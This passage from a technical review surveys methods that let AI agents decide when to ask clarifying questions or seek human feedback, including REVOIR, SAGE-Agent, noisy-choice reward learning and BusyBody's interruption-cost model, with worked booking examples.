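The agent scored higher in seven of these twelve cases, tied in two and scored slightly lower in three. In a separate comparison using Gemini on the guessing games, the agent won at costs of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, but lost at 0.10 (1.38 against 2.28) and at 0.20 (−0.96 against 0 for never asking). Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or exceeded the best baseline in 18 of 20 conditions. They don't list the 20, but the count makes sense if the three narrow losses in the table are treated as ties.

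The headline gain of "up to 1.36" points, which Dong and colleagues repeat in their abstract in the ACL proceedings, comes from the second comparison. At a cost of 0.05, the agent scored 5.01 and the best baseline 3.65. In the first table, the margin for the same model, task and cost is only 0.26. For GPT-4.1, the paper also compares 14.14 with 11.49, which would be a gain of 2.65, but this comparison includes only confidence thresholds. Asking a fixed 20 questions per animal and 10 per diagnosis scored 14.40. The abstract describes the 1.36 as a gain in "high-cost settings", but 0.05 is the middle of the five costs, and the agent lost at the two higher ones.

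Gemini's score of −0.96 at the highest cost means it must have overestimated what it would gain by asking. An agent that asks only when the estimated net value is positive should do at least as well on average as one that never asks, provided its estimates are right. One likely reason for the error is that the agent picks the question with the highest estimate, which tends to be an overestimate.

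The strongest argument for the method is that it adapts to the stakes without retuning. Dong and colleagues show this with two selected games. In the first, the agent using the method stopped asking about an animal after eight questions, when the next was worth only its cost of 0.05, and guessed correctly. An agent waiting for 90% confidence would have asked 17. In the second, a medical game, an agent with that threshold would have stopped after nine questions and given the wrong diagnosis. The agent using the method calculated that another question was still worth 0.70 points, asked thirteen in total and got the diagnosis right. The overall results for GPT-4.1 at a cost of 0.05 also favour the method over every confidence threshold in the guessing games.

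The method is "parameter-free" only in that it has no threshold. Someone still has to decide that a diagnosis is worth ten times as much as an animal and that each question carries a penalty of 0.05.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, tested their own adaptation of the method with Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. The adaptation scored higher than the plain model in eight of ten settings, with the largest gain on travel planning (49% against 27%), but it scored lower in an environment called Telepathy (39% against 49%). This is only an indirect test of the original method, because they tuned a threshold for the adaptation and used the adaptation as a baseline for their own system.

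### REVOIR's guesses at what the user means

When a question is ambiguous, REVOIR, the assistant that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built, prompts a language model for five guesses at what the user wants to know, so it doesn't need a list of possibilities in advance. The model scores each guess from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and REVOIR divides each score by the total to get a probability. For example, three guesses with scores of 8, 4 and 4 would get probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, even if the first isn't actually twice as likely as each of the others. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues preferred these scores to token probabilities, which often change with typos or the length of a text.

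REVOIR then drafts five questions. For each question, it simulates one reply per guess. After each reply, it updates its belief and drafts an answer to the user's original request. A model scores that draft from 0 to 1 against every guess, and the weighted average of these scores is the expected value of acting after the reply.

The cost depends on how many words the user has to read and write. The user sets a budget for each, and every message is free up to its budget:

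Cost = max(0, words written − B_user) / B_user + max(0, words read − B_agent) / B_agent

With a writing budget of 50 words, the penalty is 0.2 for a 60-word reply and 1 for a 100-word reply, which is as much as the difference between a worthless answer and a perfect one. A short exchange has no penalty, even if it is the tenth in a row, so the formula doesn't represent a user who gradually loses patience. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, raising the reading budget from 100 words to 400 and the writing budget from 50 to 200 still increased the average number of questions REVOIR asked from 1.9 to 5.6. The correctness of the final answers rose from 0.537 to 0.553.

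### Acting first and being corrected

When the user can correct a first attempt, REVOIR adds the value of that correction to the value of acting:

V_act = expected score now + P(correction) · (expected score after correction − cost of correction)

Suppose the assistant can show the traveller a provisional booking, and that correcting it or answering a question takes the traveller effort worth 0.5 points. The flexible ticket is right 70% of the time, and otherwise the traveller corrects it, so proposing it has an expected score of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9.5 = 9.85. Asking first scores 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. The assistant should therefore propose the ticket, since it then needs the traveller's help only 30% of the time rather than every time. If undoing a wrong booking also incurs a 2-point fee, proposing the ticket scores 9.25, so asking first is better.

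REVOIR estimates the probability of a correction as one minus the probability it assigns to its most likely guess. In the ticket example, this estimate is correct if the belief is calibrated. An overconfident assistant will underestimate both how often it will be corrected and the fees that result.

### Comparing task value with information gain

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with several recorded interpretations. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and graded the final answers from 0 to 1. To find out whether the task score matters, they built a variant, REIGN, which keeps the belief and the costs but values a question by how much it reduces entropy. They also tried an agent that asks questions until its entropy falls below a threshold.

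When the conversation ended with the assistant's answer, both alternatives were about as accurate as REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. With Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR reached its best score of 0.553 with 5.6 questions, while REIGN asked up to nine and stayed below 0.54. When the user could correct the answer, REIGN's best score was slightly higher than REVOIR's (0.58 against 0.57), but it took 6.9 questions and corrections, compared with 3.6 for REVOIR.

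These grades leave little room for one method to beat another. Answering immediately scored between 0.50 and 0.56, and even an agent that had seen the right answer and reworded it scored only about 0.62. The experiment is therefore better evidence that counting task value reduces the number of questions asked than that it improves answers. The value of asking fewer questions depends on the user. With Llama-3.1-8B and no corrections, REVOIR had the best overall score whenever avoiding one question was worth more than 0.008 points of correctness.

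Ordinary reasoning did not produce the same behaviour. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, prompting it to think before choosing whether to ask or answer. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few clarifying questions, and its answers didn't improve consistently. Other reasoning models showed a similar trend. The researchers think the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer instead of considering whether they have understood the question. Longer reasoning may also make a model more certain of one interpretation. The number of questions alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

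Their second test was ADAPT, in which an agent in a text-based kitchen prepares meals for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. They compared their method with Reflection-DPO, which fine-tunes a model to ask useful questions. All the systems used Llama-3.1-70B.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| REVOIR with example users in the prompt | 56–59% | About a fifth as many as Reflection-DPO |
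| REVOIR without examples | 50–52% | About an eleventh as many as always asking |
| Reflection-DPO | 44% | Baseline for the first row |

The lower figure in each REVOIR range is for users unlike those in the examples. REVOIR had some advantages besides the value calculation. It used the benchmark's own formula to measure success, though with guessed preferences, and the results given here are for the best of several ways of updating its belief. It was also at a disadvantage because it had to ask all its questions before starting to cook. The researchers set the penalty for each question at only 0.0005, so a question was worth asking if it raised expected satisfaction by more than 0.05 percentage points. The small number of questions is more impressive because REVOIR had almost no incentive to ask fewer.

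Both tests used simulated users, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked the question-answering test against human annotators. People agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases (81%), and with the automatic grade for quality in 41 of 57 (72%). Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call this high agreement. But the differences in correctness between REVOIR and REIGN are only a few hundredths of a point, so any bias in the automatic grader towards a certain style of answer could outweigh them. The differences in the number of questions are much larger. REVOIR also did well with an inattentive simulated user, although real users may be difficult in other ways.

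### Questions about the settings of a tool

An agent often acts by calling a tool with parameters, such as the recipient and text of a message. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, use the tool's specification to work out what is uncertain. If a user says "call Alex from work" and the address book has two people called Alex, an agent that looks only at the wording may ask which one, even when the address book shows that only one of them has a work number.

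Their system, SAGE-Agent, has a language model propose candidate tool calls and mark any parameter that the request doesn't settle. A settled parameter gets a probability of 1. An unsettled one with *n* possible values gets 1/*n*, and one with unlimited values gets a very small number. Multiplying these and rescaling gives each candidate *c* a probability π(c). The value of a question is the expected rise in the probability of the best candidate:

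EVPI(q) = Σ_r P(r | q) · max_c π(c | q, r) − max_c π(c)

EVPI stands for expected value of perfect information. Its formula is the usual one for value of information, with a utility of 1 for the right call and 0 for any other.

Suppose an agent has to book one of ten meeting rooms at one of two times. Its best guess has a 1/20 chance of being right. Asking about the room raises this to 1/2, so that question is worth 0.45. Asking about the time raises it to only 1/10, so that question is worth 0.05. The agent asks about the room first. Once it knows the room, the question about the time is worth 0.5, because the answer raises the chance of being right from 1/2 to 1.

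To stop the agent from repeating itself, Suri and colleagues charge for each parameter it has already asked about:

Cost(q) = λ · Σ_a n_a

The sum covers the parameters *a* that the question concerns, and n_a is the number of earlier questions about *a*. The first question about a parameter has no penalty, the second has a penalty of λ and the third 2λ. The agent stops asking when the best net value falls below a set fraction of its best candidate's probability, so a question needs a higher net value as the agent becomes more confident.

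This approach does not rely on a language model's unreliable confidence, except when the model decides which parameters the request leaves open. But it does not use most of what the agent knows about the user. If a traveller has chosen an aisle seat on each of their last twenty flights, the formula still gives aisle and window seats the same probability. It also treats all mistakes as equally bad, so sending a confidential file to the wrong person counts as no worse than saving it in the wrong folder.

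Suri and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent on ClarifyBench, their own set of 716 tasks in document editing, vehicle control, share trading, travel and file management. A language model again played the user. On ambiguous tasks, SAGE-Agent's coverage was 7% to 39% higher than that of the other methods, which asked 1.5 to 2.7 times as many questions.

### When looking one step ahead is not enough

All of these agents use one-step estimates. In the ticket example, a one-step estimate assigns zero value to the opinion of the colleague who is right 70% of the time.

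Suppose the assistant can consult two such colleagues, whose mistakes are independent. It should switch to cheap only if both say "cheap"; after any other pair of replies, flexible is still the best choice. Asking both corrects the booking with probability 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147 and makes it wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063. The two opinions together are therefore worth 10 × (0.147 − 0.063) = 0.84 points.

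| Plan, at 0.2 points per question | Value of information | Expected cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask one colleague | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Ask both | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Ask the second only if the first says "cheap" | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

A one-step agent considers only the first two rows and never asks anyone. The last plan is the best because the second opinion is irrelevant if the first colleague says "flexible". The assistant asks for the second opinion only if the first colleague says "cheap", which has probability 0.42, so the plan has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.42 × 0.2 = 0.284. After hearing "cheap", even a one-step agent would ask for the second opinion, since it raises the expected score from 5 to 7. But it never gets that far, because it ignores that the first question can make the second one useful.

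A one-step agent with accurate beliefs can stop asking too early, but it never asks when it should have acted. When the benefit of one answer alone outweighs the burden of asking, asking and then acting is better than acting now, and the option to ask more questions can only increase that advantage. The agent can still ask questions in a poor order.

The problem can be severe, as in the animal game. With 100 equally likely animals, a yes/no reply raises the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 2%, so the first question is worth only 0.01 points. If each question deducts 0.05 points, an agent that calculates this one-step value accurately would guess immediately and nearly always be wrong. Dong and colleagues' agent, using GPT-4.1, instead asked an average of 11.5 questions and guessed correctly 74% of the time. Its net score was about 0.17 per game, compared with 0.01 for guessing immediately.

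The agent must therefore have overestimated the value of its early questions. In the game shown in the paper, the model's stated confidence after one reply was 5%, yet the agent valued another question at 0.26 points. If no animal has a probability above 5%, a question with three possible replies ("yes", "no" and "maybe") can't be worth more than 0.10 points. The inflated estimates seem to have compensated for the short horizon. This was lucky, and a better-calibrated model might have played worse with the same algorithm.

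On flights, the agent seems to have stopped asking questions too early when each one cost 0.05 points. At a cost of 0.01, GPT-4.1 asked 1.49 questions on average and earned 0.36 points before costs. At 0.05, it asked 0.82 and earned 0.29. The additional questions therefore earned about 0.10 points each, twice the higher cost. The difference is small and the tables give no margin of error, but a one-step estimate would be expected to stop too early.

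### Planning several queries ahead

An agent could avoid these mistakes by considering every sequence of questions and replies. With five candidate questions and two possible replies to each, it has to evaluate 10 beliefs to look one step ahead, 110 for two steps and 1,110 for three. Ten steps would take over 11 billion evaluations, each needing at least one call to the language model.

Better algorithms can avoid some of this work, but not in general. The formal model of the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent chooses a series of actions without knowing the true state of the world. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that finding the best plan for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard, so computer scientists don't expect any efficient method to solve every case. Krause and Guestrin,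 in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2009), gave efficient algorithms for choosing observations when the unknowns form a simple chain, but showed that the problem becomes intractable for networks only somewhat more complex. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that existing POMDP solvers can't handle goals and conversations in ordinary language. They list the one-step estimate as a limitation of REVOIR.

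The best plan is still easy to calculate for small problems. The ticket assistant's belief is a single number, so this holds even with an unlimited supply of independent colleagues. If each consultation deducts 0.2 points, the assistant should keep asking until "flexible" leads by two replies or "cheap" leads by four. It then consults 5.4 colleagues on average and makes an average net gain of 1.19 points, more than twice the gain with only two colleagues available.

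For larger problems, a designer can have the agent evaluate a few combinations of questions as well as single ones. Five candidate questions form only ten pairs, and checking them would reveal the value of asking both colleagues, but not the value of three answers that are useful only together. The agent can also simulate a sample of possible conversations to the end instead of working through all of them, though each simulated turn requires more calls to the model and relies on the model's assumptions about the user.

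Information gain can be used in place of value of information and takes less computation to estimate. It is above zero for the first colleague's opinion, but the designer then has to decide how many points one bit of information is worth.

The agent can also learn the value of a question from complete attempts at a task. Huang and colleagues run the task several times from the same point in a conversation, sometimes making the agent ask a particular question and sometimes letting it continue without intervention. The difference in average final score is the value of that question to that agent. If the ticket assistant would go on to ask a second colleague after hearing "cheap", the first question's value includes the eventual gain. If the assistant would ignore or misuse the reply, the measured value is zero or negative. They train a small predictor on these differences, and the agent asks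 the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero.

Their system trains the agent at the same time and had the highest average score in all ten settings. On travel planning it scored 64%, compared with 49% for their adaptation of Dong and colleagues' method. Most of that gain came from training the agent, which still scored 59% when it chose its questions without the predictor. The value of a question changes as the agent improves, so Huang and colleagues must collect new comparisons throughout training. Each comparison requires repeating a conversation from the same point with the same hidden goal, which is easy with a simulated user but rarely possible with a real one.

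## Choosing which human feedback to ask for

In the ticket example, the traveller could name the right ticket, but people often can't describe what they want so directly. Few travellers could put a price on an extra hour of sleep, though most could choose between a cheap flight at 6 a.m. and a more expensive one at 9 a.m. In reward learning, an agent uses feedback such as these choices to infer a person's preferences. It represents them as a reward function, which supplies the utilities in the value-of-information formula.

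The agent usually describes each option by a list of features, such as price, departure time and number of stops. An option's reward is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight for how much the person cares about it. The weights are the unknown θ. After each choice, the agent updates its belief about the weights by Bayes' rule, which requires the probability that a person with given weights would make that choice.

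### The noisy-choice model

Most work on reward learning assumes that people usually pick the better option but sometimes slip, especially when the options are close. If A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost never pick the worse option. At β = 1, they pick A 73% of the time if it is better for them by 1 point, and 95% of the time if it is better by 3 points. Researchers call β "rationality", but a low value may just mean that the person is tired or that the options are hard to compare.

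The colleagues in the ticket example erred at the same rate whatever the truth was, so the more reliable colleague's opinion was always worth at least as much as the other's. Under the noisy-choice model, the error rate depends on how much better one option is, so mistakes also give information about the size of that difference. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that asking a less reliable person is therefore often more informative.

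Suppose the assistant is booking a flight for a family whose members all want the same thing but differ in how carefully they choose. It knows that they prefer a direct flight to a layover, and it considers it equally likely that they prefer it by 1 point or by 3. The direct flight carries a surcharge worth 2 points, so it is the right booking only if they prefer it by 3. The assistant asks one family member which flight they would take if the prices were equal.

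| β of the person asked | Picks direct if it is better by 1 | Picks direct if it is better by 3 | Value of the answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.998 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.99999 | 0.01 |
| Perfect chooser | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A perfect chooser picks the direct flight whether the preference is weak or strong, so the choice reveals nothing about its strength. At β = 1, the reply "layover" is more than five times as likely if the preference is weak as if it is strong, so an assistant that hears it should book the layover.

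The less careful person has this advantage only because the question is poor. If the assistant instead asked "would you pay the surcharge to fly direct?", a perfect chooser's answer would be worth 0.5 points and the answer of someone with β = 1 only 0.23. Barnett and colleagues drew their comparisons at random to study the choice of person on its own. An agent that can design its own questions has less reason to seek out careless people.

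For each available person, their algorithm predicts how far its belief would be from the true weights after that person's answer, then asks the person with the lowest expected error. Barnett and colleagues call this the value of information, but it measures how accurate the belief would be, whether or not the accuracy would change a decision. They tested the algorithm on a simulated task of learning restaurant preferences from 21 people whose β ranged from 0 to 4. Over 100 comparisons, it learned the weights more accurately than always asking the most reliable person or picking someone at random. It began with reliable people, whose answers quickly settle which option is better, and moved to less reliable ones to learn how much better that option is.

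### Estimating how reliable a person is

The algorithm needs everyone's β in advance. This is a strong requirement, because β and the difference in reward appear in the formula only as a product. Someone with β = 1 and a preference of 3 points and someone with β = 3 and a preference of 1 point both pick the better option 95% of the time. From the choices alone, an agent can't distinguish a careless person with strong preferences from a careful person with weak ones. Barnett and colleagues also assume that everyone wants the same thing, so the agent would treat a real difference in taste as error.

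Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimate β in a separate calibration phase. They give the person a known goal, ask for feedback that serves it, and find the β that best explains the person's mistakes. In simulations where agents navigated a grid of coloured squares and feedback was very noisy, estimating β from twenty pieces of calibration feedback led to much better behaviour than the usual default of β = 1, and did about as well as knowing the true value.

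Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. Suppose a person accidentally picks the option that is 2 points worse for them. An agent that assumes β = 1 gives this slip a probability of 12%, so it shifts its odds by about 7 to 1 towards the opposite preference. An agent that assumes β = 3 gives it a probability of 0.25% and shifts its odds by about 400 to 1. Assuming too low a β makes the agent learn more slowly, but one slip misleads it less. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side.

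That advice is safer for interpreting answers than for choosing questions. In one simulation, people were very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) and very unreliable at demonstrating the behaviour they wanted (β = 0.1). An agent that assumed β = 1 for both types of feedback underestimated how reliable the comparisons were. Using the correct values to select questions made a large difference to what the agent learned.

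Real mistakes also follow patterns that a single number can't capture. Fitting β helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or paid too much attention to extreme events, though a model of the actual bias often did much better. It didn't help when they were systematically optimistic or pessimistic. In a study with seven real users, fitting β helped with demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls, and it helped especially when the agent chose between demonstrations and comparisons. It made little difference for comparisons alone, because the users made few mistakes. Calibration also requires people to adopt an assigned goal, and they may be more or less careful when judging what they themselves want.

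### Questions that are easy to answer

An agent that chooses questions only by how uncertain it is about the answer will ask some that people can't answer. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that knows its owner wants to merge at between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 is better would split the range in half, but the owner couldn't tell the two speeds apart.

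Expected information gain accounts for this if the agent has a model of how people choose. For a question *q* with answer *y*, the formula for the gain can be rearranged as

EIG(q) = H(y | agent's belief) − average of H(y | the person's true preferences)

The first term is the agent's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is how unsure the person would be when giving it. In the Battleship experiments, the second term was the same for every question because the Spotter had a 10% chance of answering any question wrongly. Here it depends on the question. Suppose each mile per hour away from the owner's ideal speed loses 1 point, and β = 1. The agent is equally unsure how the owner will answer "24.9 or 25.1?" and "22 or 28?". But the first question provides less than 0.01 bits of information, while the second provides about 0.76 because most owners would find the second question easy to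 answer.

This is compatible with learning from mistakes. A choice is informative if people with some preferences would find it hard and people with others would find it easy, as with the direct flight, but useless if everyone would find it equally hard.

An earlier method, volume removal, scores a question only by how uncertain the agent is about the answer. Bıyık and colleagues prove that it gives its highest possible score to a question with two identical options, because nobody can predict which one a person will pick. They compared volume removal with information gain in a study where 15 people judged simulated driving and ball-tossing and 12 judged the movements of a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour that resulted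 from those questions.

The researchers also subtract a cost from each question's information gain and prove that the agent should stop when no question has a positive net gain. This stopping rule is correct for a list of questions fixed in advance, but not always for an agent that can adapt, because one answer can make the next more informative. If asking each of the two colleagues, who are each right 70% of the time, costs the equivalent of 0.102 bits, an agent following the rule asks neither. Yet asking the first, and then the second only if the first says "cheap", gains 0.150 bits on average at an average cost of 0.145 bits.

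### Asking about what earlier teaching missed

People who teach a robot by demonstration can't attend to everything at once. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry coffee may keep the cup well away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from a person nearby. A robot that assumes the demonstration reflects everything its teacher cares about may wrongly conclude that this distance doesn't matter, and its first questions then go towards correcting that mistake.

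Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, first identify which features the demonstrations taught well, which they neglected and which are irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its beliefs about the neglected ones and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It still chooses comparisons by information gain, but most of its uncertainty now concerns the neglected features, so its questions focus on them. It can also tell the person which features to consider when answering.

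In simulation, the corrected belief improved reward over the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, across 20 configurations. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in one configuration. When the method wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, the robot discarded good information and started out worse than one with a correct diagnosis.

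Telling people which feature to focus on helped at first but could hurt performance later. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, performance in simulation peaked after a few questions and then declined. If people compare two movements only by how close the cup comes to a person, the robot can't learn from their answers how much that distance matters relative to keeping the cup upright. Merker and colleagues suggest asking people to consider more features as the robot learns, but they haven't tested this.

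In a study with 12 participants, the corrected belief and the explanations each significantly improved what the robot learned after ten questions, and the two worked better together than their separate effects would predict. Participants found questions with explanations easier. When they ranked the four versions overall, they showed no significant preference, and one participant said they liked balancing the features themselves. The researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis and told participants what goal to teach, so the study didn't test how well the method finds gaps in what people convey about their own wishes.

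### Choosing the form of feedback

Comparisons are quick to answer, but each can provide at most 1 bit of information. A demonstration can convey much more because the person is choosing among all the things the robot might do, but this also leaves more room for error. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative when people were reliable (high β), but that comparisons were more informative than demonstrations at low β, even with the same β for both. The agent can restrict a comparison to two options that differ in a useful way, whereas a careless demonstration may show it nothing useful.

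Bıyık and colleagues recommend starting with a demonstration and then asking questions about what it didn't settle. In their simulated driving task, an agent that began with one demonstration learned as much from 10 comparisons as an agent without one learned from 30. With a simulated robot arm that was hard to control, however, starting with three demonstrations led to slower learning than starting with one, because the demonstrations were poor and made the agent confident in the wrong weights.

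People can also approve or reject an action, correct it, or rank two actions. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let a robot choose among formats like these while it learns to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. The robot chooses using a score designed to favour formats that are informative, easy for the person and likely to get a reply, with a bonus for formats it has rarely tried. In four simulated domains, the method caused about as much damage as the best alternative, or less.

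The score divides value by effort instead of subtracting effort from value, which makes sense for a robot with a fixed budget of effort but would mislead one that was free to stop. A quick approval worth 1 point that takes 0.1 points of effort has a better ratio than a correction worth 5 that takes 1, but the correction has a net value of 4 and the approval only 0.9. The method also assumes that people answer accurately and that the robot knows how much effort each format takes. Anand and Saisubramanian did not test it with real users.

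### When feedback is worth paying for

*Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, by Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, applies the value of information to an agent that takes a sequence of actions and can ask a human operator for help. The agent estimates how much an answer would improve its whole plan, instead of a single action, and asks only if this gain outweighs the downside of asking.

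The estimate counts the benefit to all the agent's later actions but assumes that the agent will learn nothing more after this answer. In a nine-square grid with penalties on two squares, the agent could ask where an action was likely to take it. Queries chosen using the estimate raised its expected reward by 0.715 on average, compared with 0.382 for random queries. The best single query, picked with hindsight, raised it by 0.740.

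The assumption can make the agent ask when it shouldn't. In a smaller task, the agent estimated that a query was worth 0.0212. When the researchers also gave it two random pieces of information afterwards, the query added only 0.0121, because the agent would have learned some of the same things without asking. With a penalty of 0.015 for asking, the agent would have asked even though the penalty outweighed the benefit. One-step estimates can therefore lead to too many queries, not just too few, when the agent can still learn after it acts.

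The agent can also ask too soon. Cohn and colleagues made it wait until at least one possible answer would change its next action. In the grid, this raised the gain from 0.715 to 0.869, because the agent asked about a dangerous square only once it came near it. Waiting made no difference for questions about how good or bad each square was, because those answers helped the agent plan its route from the start.

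Shah and colleagues make a more general argument for waiting in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). An agent that learns a reward function before acting has to ask in advance about everything it might need to know, whereas one that can ask while it acts can limit its questions to those that affect its current choices. Suppose the traveller's flight has a 5% chance of being cancelled, and their hotel preference matters only if it is. If each question subtracts 0.5 points, asking beforehand always loses 0.5, while asking only after a cancellation loses 0.025 on average. Waiting is a mistake if the traveller will be out of reach once the flight is cancelled.

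Asking for feedback on results can also carry a penalty. In active reinforcement learning, the agent sees how much reward an action earned only if it asks, and each request lowers its score. As with questions to travellers, much of the benefit may come in later decisions. If a question takes away 1 point but improves every future booking by 0.02 points, the agent recovers the point after 50 bookings, so it has to estimate how long the knowledge will stay useful.

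Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, argue that developers should build this trade-off into the agent's objective instead of collecting human feedback first and then deploying the agent. They say that an agent that maximises its total reward will behave as people would wish if that reward accurately reflects both the burden of asking questions and the outcomes people want.

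In a toy problem used to study the idea, an agent repeatedly chooses among several actions, each of which produces one of two outcomes with an unknown probability. A person's preference between the outcomes is also unknown and can differ from action to action. The agent sees the outcomes but never its reward. It can ask about the person's preferences, but it loses 1 point for each question.

An agent that stops learning after a fixed period has some chance of settling on the wrong action and repeating it forever, so its regret, or total expected shortfall, grows in proportion to time. The regret of an agent that keeps asking on a fixed schedule grows the same way, because it keeps losing points on questions whose answers it no longer needs. Thompson sampling, a popular method that picks each action with the probability that it is the best one, also fails, because it never asks. Asking a question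 always loses a point, so it is never the best action in itself.

Jeon and Van Roy report that information-directed sampling avoids these failures. At each step, it weighs the reward the agent gives up against the information it gains, using the same kind of ratio as Lu and colleagues' regret bound. Its total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The agent keeps exploring, but less often over time, and only when the information is worth the lost reward.

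This is good evidence against fixed schedules for asking, but weaker evidence that setting the right penalty for each question produces aligned behaviour. The toy problem defines reward by what the person really wants, and the person's answers reflect those preferences without distortion. In practice, a developer would have to secure both conditions and set a penalty that accounts for every drawback of asking. Even then, the agent has no reason to consult people once it is sure enough of what they want. Deference can end the same way in an assistance game, where the agent and a person share a goal that only the person knows at the start.

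## Correcting the estimates with human judgements

A person's judgement that a question wasn't worth asking is hard to learn from, because it could mean that the question was irrelevant, that the agent should already have known the answer, or that the interruption was too disruptive. A designer can find out which by asking the person about each possibility separately.

| Ingredient | Question for the person | Estimate to correct |
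|---|---|---|
| Goal relevance | "Did this change what should be done?" | How much the replies improve the choice |
| Prior knowledge | "Should it have known this?" | The agent's belief before asking |
| Acquisition cost | "Was this worth interrupting you?" | The points subtracted for asking |

### What each assessment measures

The word "should" in the relevance question matters because a changed booking is not always a better one. The traveller's own reply is worth 3 points and changes the booking in 30 of every 100 cases, always for the better. The opinion of the colleague who is right 80% of the time is worth only 1 point, but it changes the booking in 38 of every 100 cases, and 14 of those changes replace the right ticket with the wrong one. If people reported only whether the booking changed, the assistant would conclude that the colleague was the better source.

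A single assessment of relevance is weak evidence of whether the assistant's estimate was right, since even a perfect answer from the traveller leaves the booking unchanged 70% of the time. The assistant has to compare how often it expected answers to improve the booking with how often they did. If it expected 30 better bookings from 100 questions and got 5, its estimate was too high.

The question "Should it have known this?" separates avoidable gaps in the agent's knowledge from unavoidable ones. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, makes a similar distinction when it labels programmers' messages. A message counts as pushback if it corrects, rejects, interrupts or redirects the agent's work, but not if it answers the agent's question or adds something the agent couldn't have known.

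If the answer was in the traveller's calendar, or the traveller gave it last week, the assistant should have used that answer instead of asking. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot system that stores settled answers as standing preferences so that the robot doesn't repeat its questions. But a stored answer can go out of date. If the traveller's needs change between trips 10% of the time, checking again is worth 10 × 0.1 = 1 point, so the assistant should still ask when the penalty for interrupting is less than that.

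"Was this worth interrupting you?" is a question about net value, so "no" can mean either that the interruption was a nuisance or that the answer was useless. If the agent's predicted gains are about right, a designer can still work out the burden of an interruption. For example, if a traveller usually says no to questions with a predicted gain below 1 point and yes to those above it, the burden is about 1 point. Asking about the interruption alone is simpler.

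### Learning the cost of an interruption

*BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) took this direct approach. The program, built at Microsoft Research, learns when its user is busy. During training, it chimes at random moments and shows a small window with two buttons, "Busy" and "Not Busy". Users set the maximum number of prompts per hour. In the background, the program records typing, switching between windows, calendar entries, nearby conversation and location. It then trains a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of different facts depend on one another, to predict which button the user would press.

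The user also states how bad an interruption is in each state, for example as the amount they would pay to avoid it. The expected cost of interruption is then

ECI = Σ_i p(I_i | E) · C(I_i)

where *E* is the evidence from the computer, I_i is a state such as "busy", and C(I_i) is the cost in that state. One participant set the cost at a dollar when busy and nothing when free, so a 70% chance of being busy gave an expected cost of 70 cents.

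Suppose the booking assistant's penalty for interrupting the traveller is 2 points when they are busy and 0.2 when they are free. If *p* is the probability that they are busy, the expected penalty is 0.2 + 1.8*p*. The assistant should then ask a question worth 1 point only when *p* is below 0.44. With a single average penalty, it would make the same decision about that question all day.

Horvitz and colleagues trained a model for each of four coworkers on 80% of that person's cases and tested it on the rest. The models for the two people with the most training cases (2,365 and 1,449) were right 87% and 85% of the time. The models for the two with fewer (789 and 470) were right 70% and 71% of the time. These accuracies are hard to judge without knowing how often each person was busy, because always predicting "busy" would be right 85% of the time for someone who was busy 85% of the time. The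 split was also random, so the training and test sets could contain reports from the same afternoon, and predicting next month's interruptions may be harder.

People judged the interruption without knowing how valuable any message would turn out to be, so hindsight could not affect their reports. Because the prompts came at random, they also covered moments when a well-trained system would have left the user alone. However, participants found the prompts "somewhat annoying", so an agent should request assessments sparingly once its estimates are good.

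### Learning which questions help

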